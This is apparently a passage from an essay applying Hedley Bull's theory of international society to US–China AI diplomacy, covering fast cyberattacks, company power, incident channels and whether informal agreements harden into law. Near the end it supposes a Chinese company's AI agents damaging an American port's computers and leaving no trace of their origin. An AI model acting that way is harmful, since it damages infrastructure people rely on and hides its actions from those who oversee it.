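Cyberattacks are already very fast, but so far they have not been decisive. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program against Ukraine. It spread around the world in hours and, by an American government estimate, did about $10 billion of damage. Ukraine's banks and ministries recovered. In February 2022, about an hour before invading, Russia disabled much of a satellite network that Ukraine's army used, but Ukraine's government survived. AI might allow many more such attacks at once. To remove the protection that Bull described, though, an attacker would also have to stop the victim from recovering or retaliating.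 Katzke and Futerman thought superintelligence might provide the sudden leap needed to do that.

Speed may do more harm by leaving governments less time to decide than by destroying states. If an attack takes minutes, a government may hand its response to software because its officials are too slow. Two automated defences could then escalate before anyone understood what had started the exchange. The rule that Bessent described would help preserve some time for thought, but it would be hardest to keep in these conditions, since each side would fear that the other had taken humans out of the decision first.

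Weak actors can already harm strong ones more than Bull assumed. North Korea's economy is tiny next to Britain's, yet its WannaCry program forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments in 2017. AI could give similar abilities to groups with no state behind them. If it also helped them make biological weapons, even a superpower would have reason to fear a small enemy, much as Hobbes thought every person has reason to fear every other.

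This change gives the United States and China more reason to cooperate, because a group that can attack one can usually attack the other. Xiao considers the spread of attack capabilities to such groups one of the most pressing cross-border risks, and Bessent said the purpose of the talks was to address it. However, each country may suspect the other of using such groups as cover. Bull's case for tolerating anarchy seems weaker than it was in 1977, but his case for shared rules seems stronger, at least among states that expect to be attacked.

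### Are companies becoming principal actors?

Bull's theory gives states the leading role, but AI companies know far more about the technology than either government does. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), he and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, proposed giving companies a formal role in governing AI.

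Bull had considered a similar possibility, a "new medievalism" in which states would share authority with other bodies, as medieval kings did with the pope above them and their vassals below. He did not think the evidence in the 1970s showed this happening. Companies had held great power before. In the early nineteenth century the English East India Company ruled much of India and had a larger army than Britain, but the British government took over its territories in 1858.

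States still appear to be the principal actors. Frontier companies have no armies, and they seem to depend on governments more than they compete with them. The American government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and officials, not executives, negotiated the September agreement. The companies have asked for regulation because they could not slow down without it.

But states now need companies' help to keep their promises. The incident channel, for example, is of little use unless companies promptly tell the government what their agents have done. With the nuclear hotline, neither superpower relied on private firms to tell it where its missiles were. An effective agreement would therefore need an American law requiring companies to report incidents within hours, and something equivalent in China.

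English School scholars seem to have published little on AI itself, and their closest work is on cyberspace. In *Cyber-diplomacy* (2017), André Barrinha and Thomas Renard described diplomats as trying to build an international society in a domain that companies, engineers and users had developed largely without them. Governments likewise came to AI after companies had made most of the important choices. The work on cyberspace shows that diplomacy can reach a new domain without displacing the private actors already there, but not whether the rules diplomats write will have much effect on what those actors build.

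### When does talk become law?

The obvious objection is that the agreements are only talk. They contain no limits, inspections or penalties, and both countries have kept racing while they talked. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

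Bull's view that many laws began as working arrangements is a partial answer, and the law on satellites is an example. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 without asking permission from the countries it passed over, and none formally protested. Soviet diplomats later argued that spy satellites were illegal, but dropped the objection in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own in orbit. A 1967 treaty declared outer space free for all states to use. In 1972 the superpowers promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to verify their arms agreements.

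Most working arrangements never get that far, and one between the United States and China has failed. In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. They set up a dialogue and a hotline, as Trump and Xi have done for AI, and the Group of 20 major economies endorsed the rule two months later. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply by 2016, though the decline had begun before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that the theft had resumed, which China denied. Bull might have taken the denial as a sign that the rule still had some standing, since China did not defend the theft, but that standing did not protect the companies that lost their secrets.

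The 2015 promise required China to give up something valuable and relied on the victim to detect violations, while the satellite rule let both superpowers keep doing what they wanted. The present AI agreements are like the satellite rule in that they require little sacrifice, so they have a fair chance of lasting. A limit on training or research would be like the 2015 promise, so a successful hotline would be poor evidence that such a limit would hold.

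Several developments would show that the rules are becoming firmer. The two governments could publish the same text, including a definition of an incident. They could write their commitments into domestic law, as Congress did in December 2024 when it put a version of the nuclear principle into a defence act. The channel could stay open through a dispute over Taiwan or chips, and under a new American president after January 2029. A government accused of breaking a rule could argue that it had complied, rather than that the rule did not apply to it.

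The most convincing sign that the two countries share such rules would be a government alerting the other to an incident against its own interest. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents damaged an American port's computers and left no trace of their origin. If China reported this and the United States responded with questions instead of sanctions, officials in both countries would have a precedent to follow the next time. If the United States punished China for the admission, such reports would probably stop.
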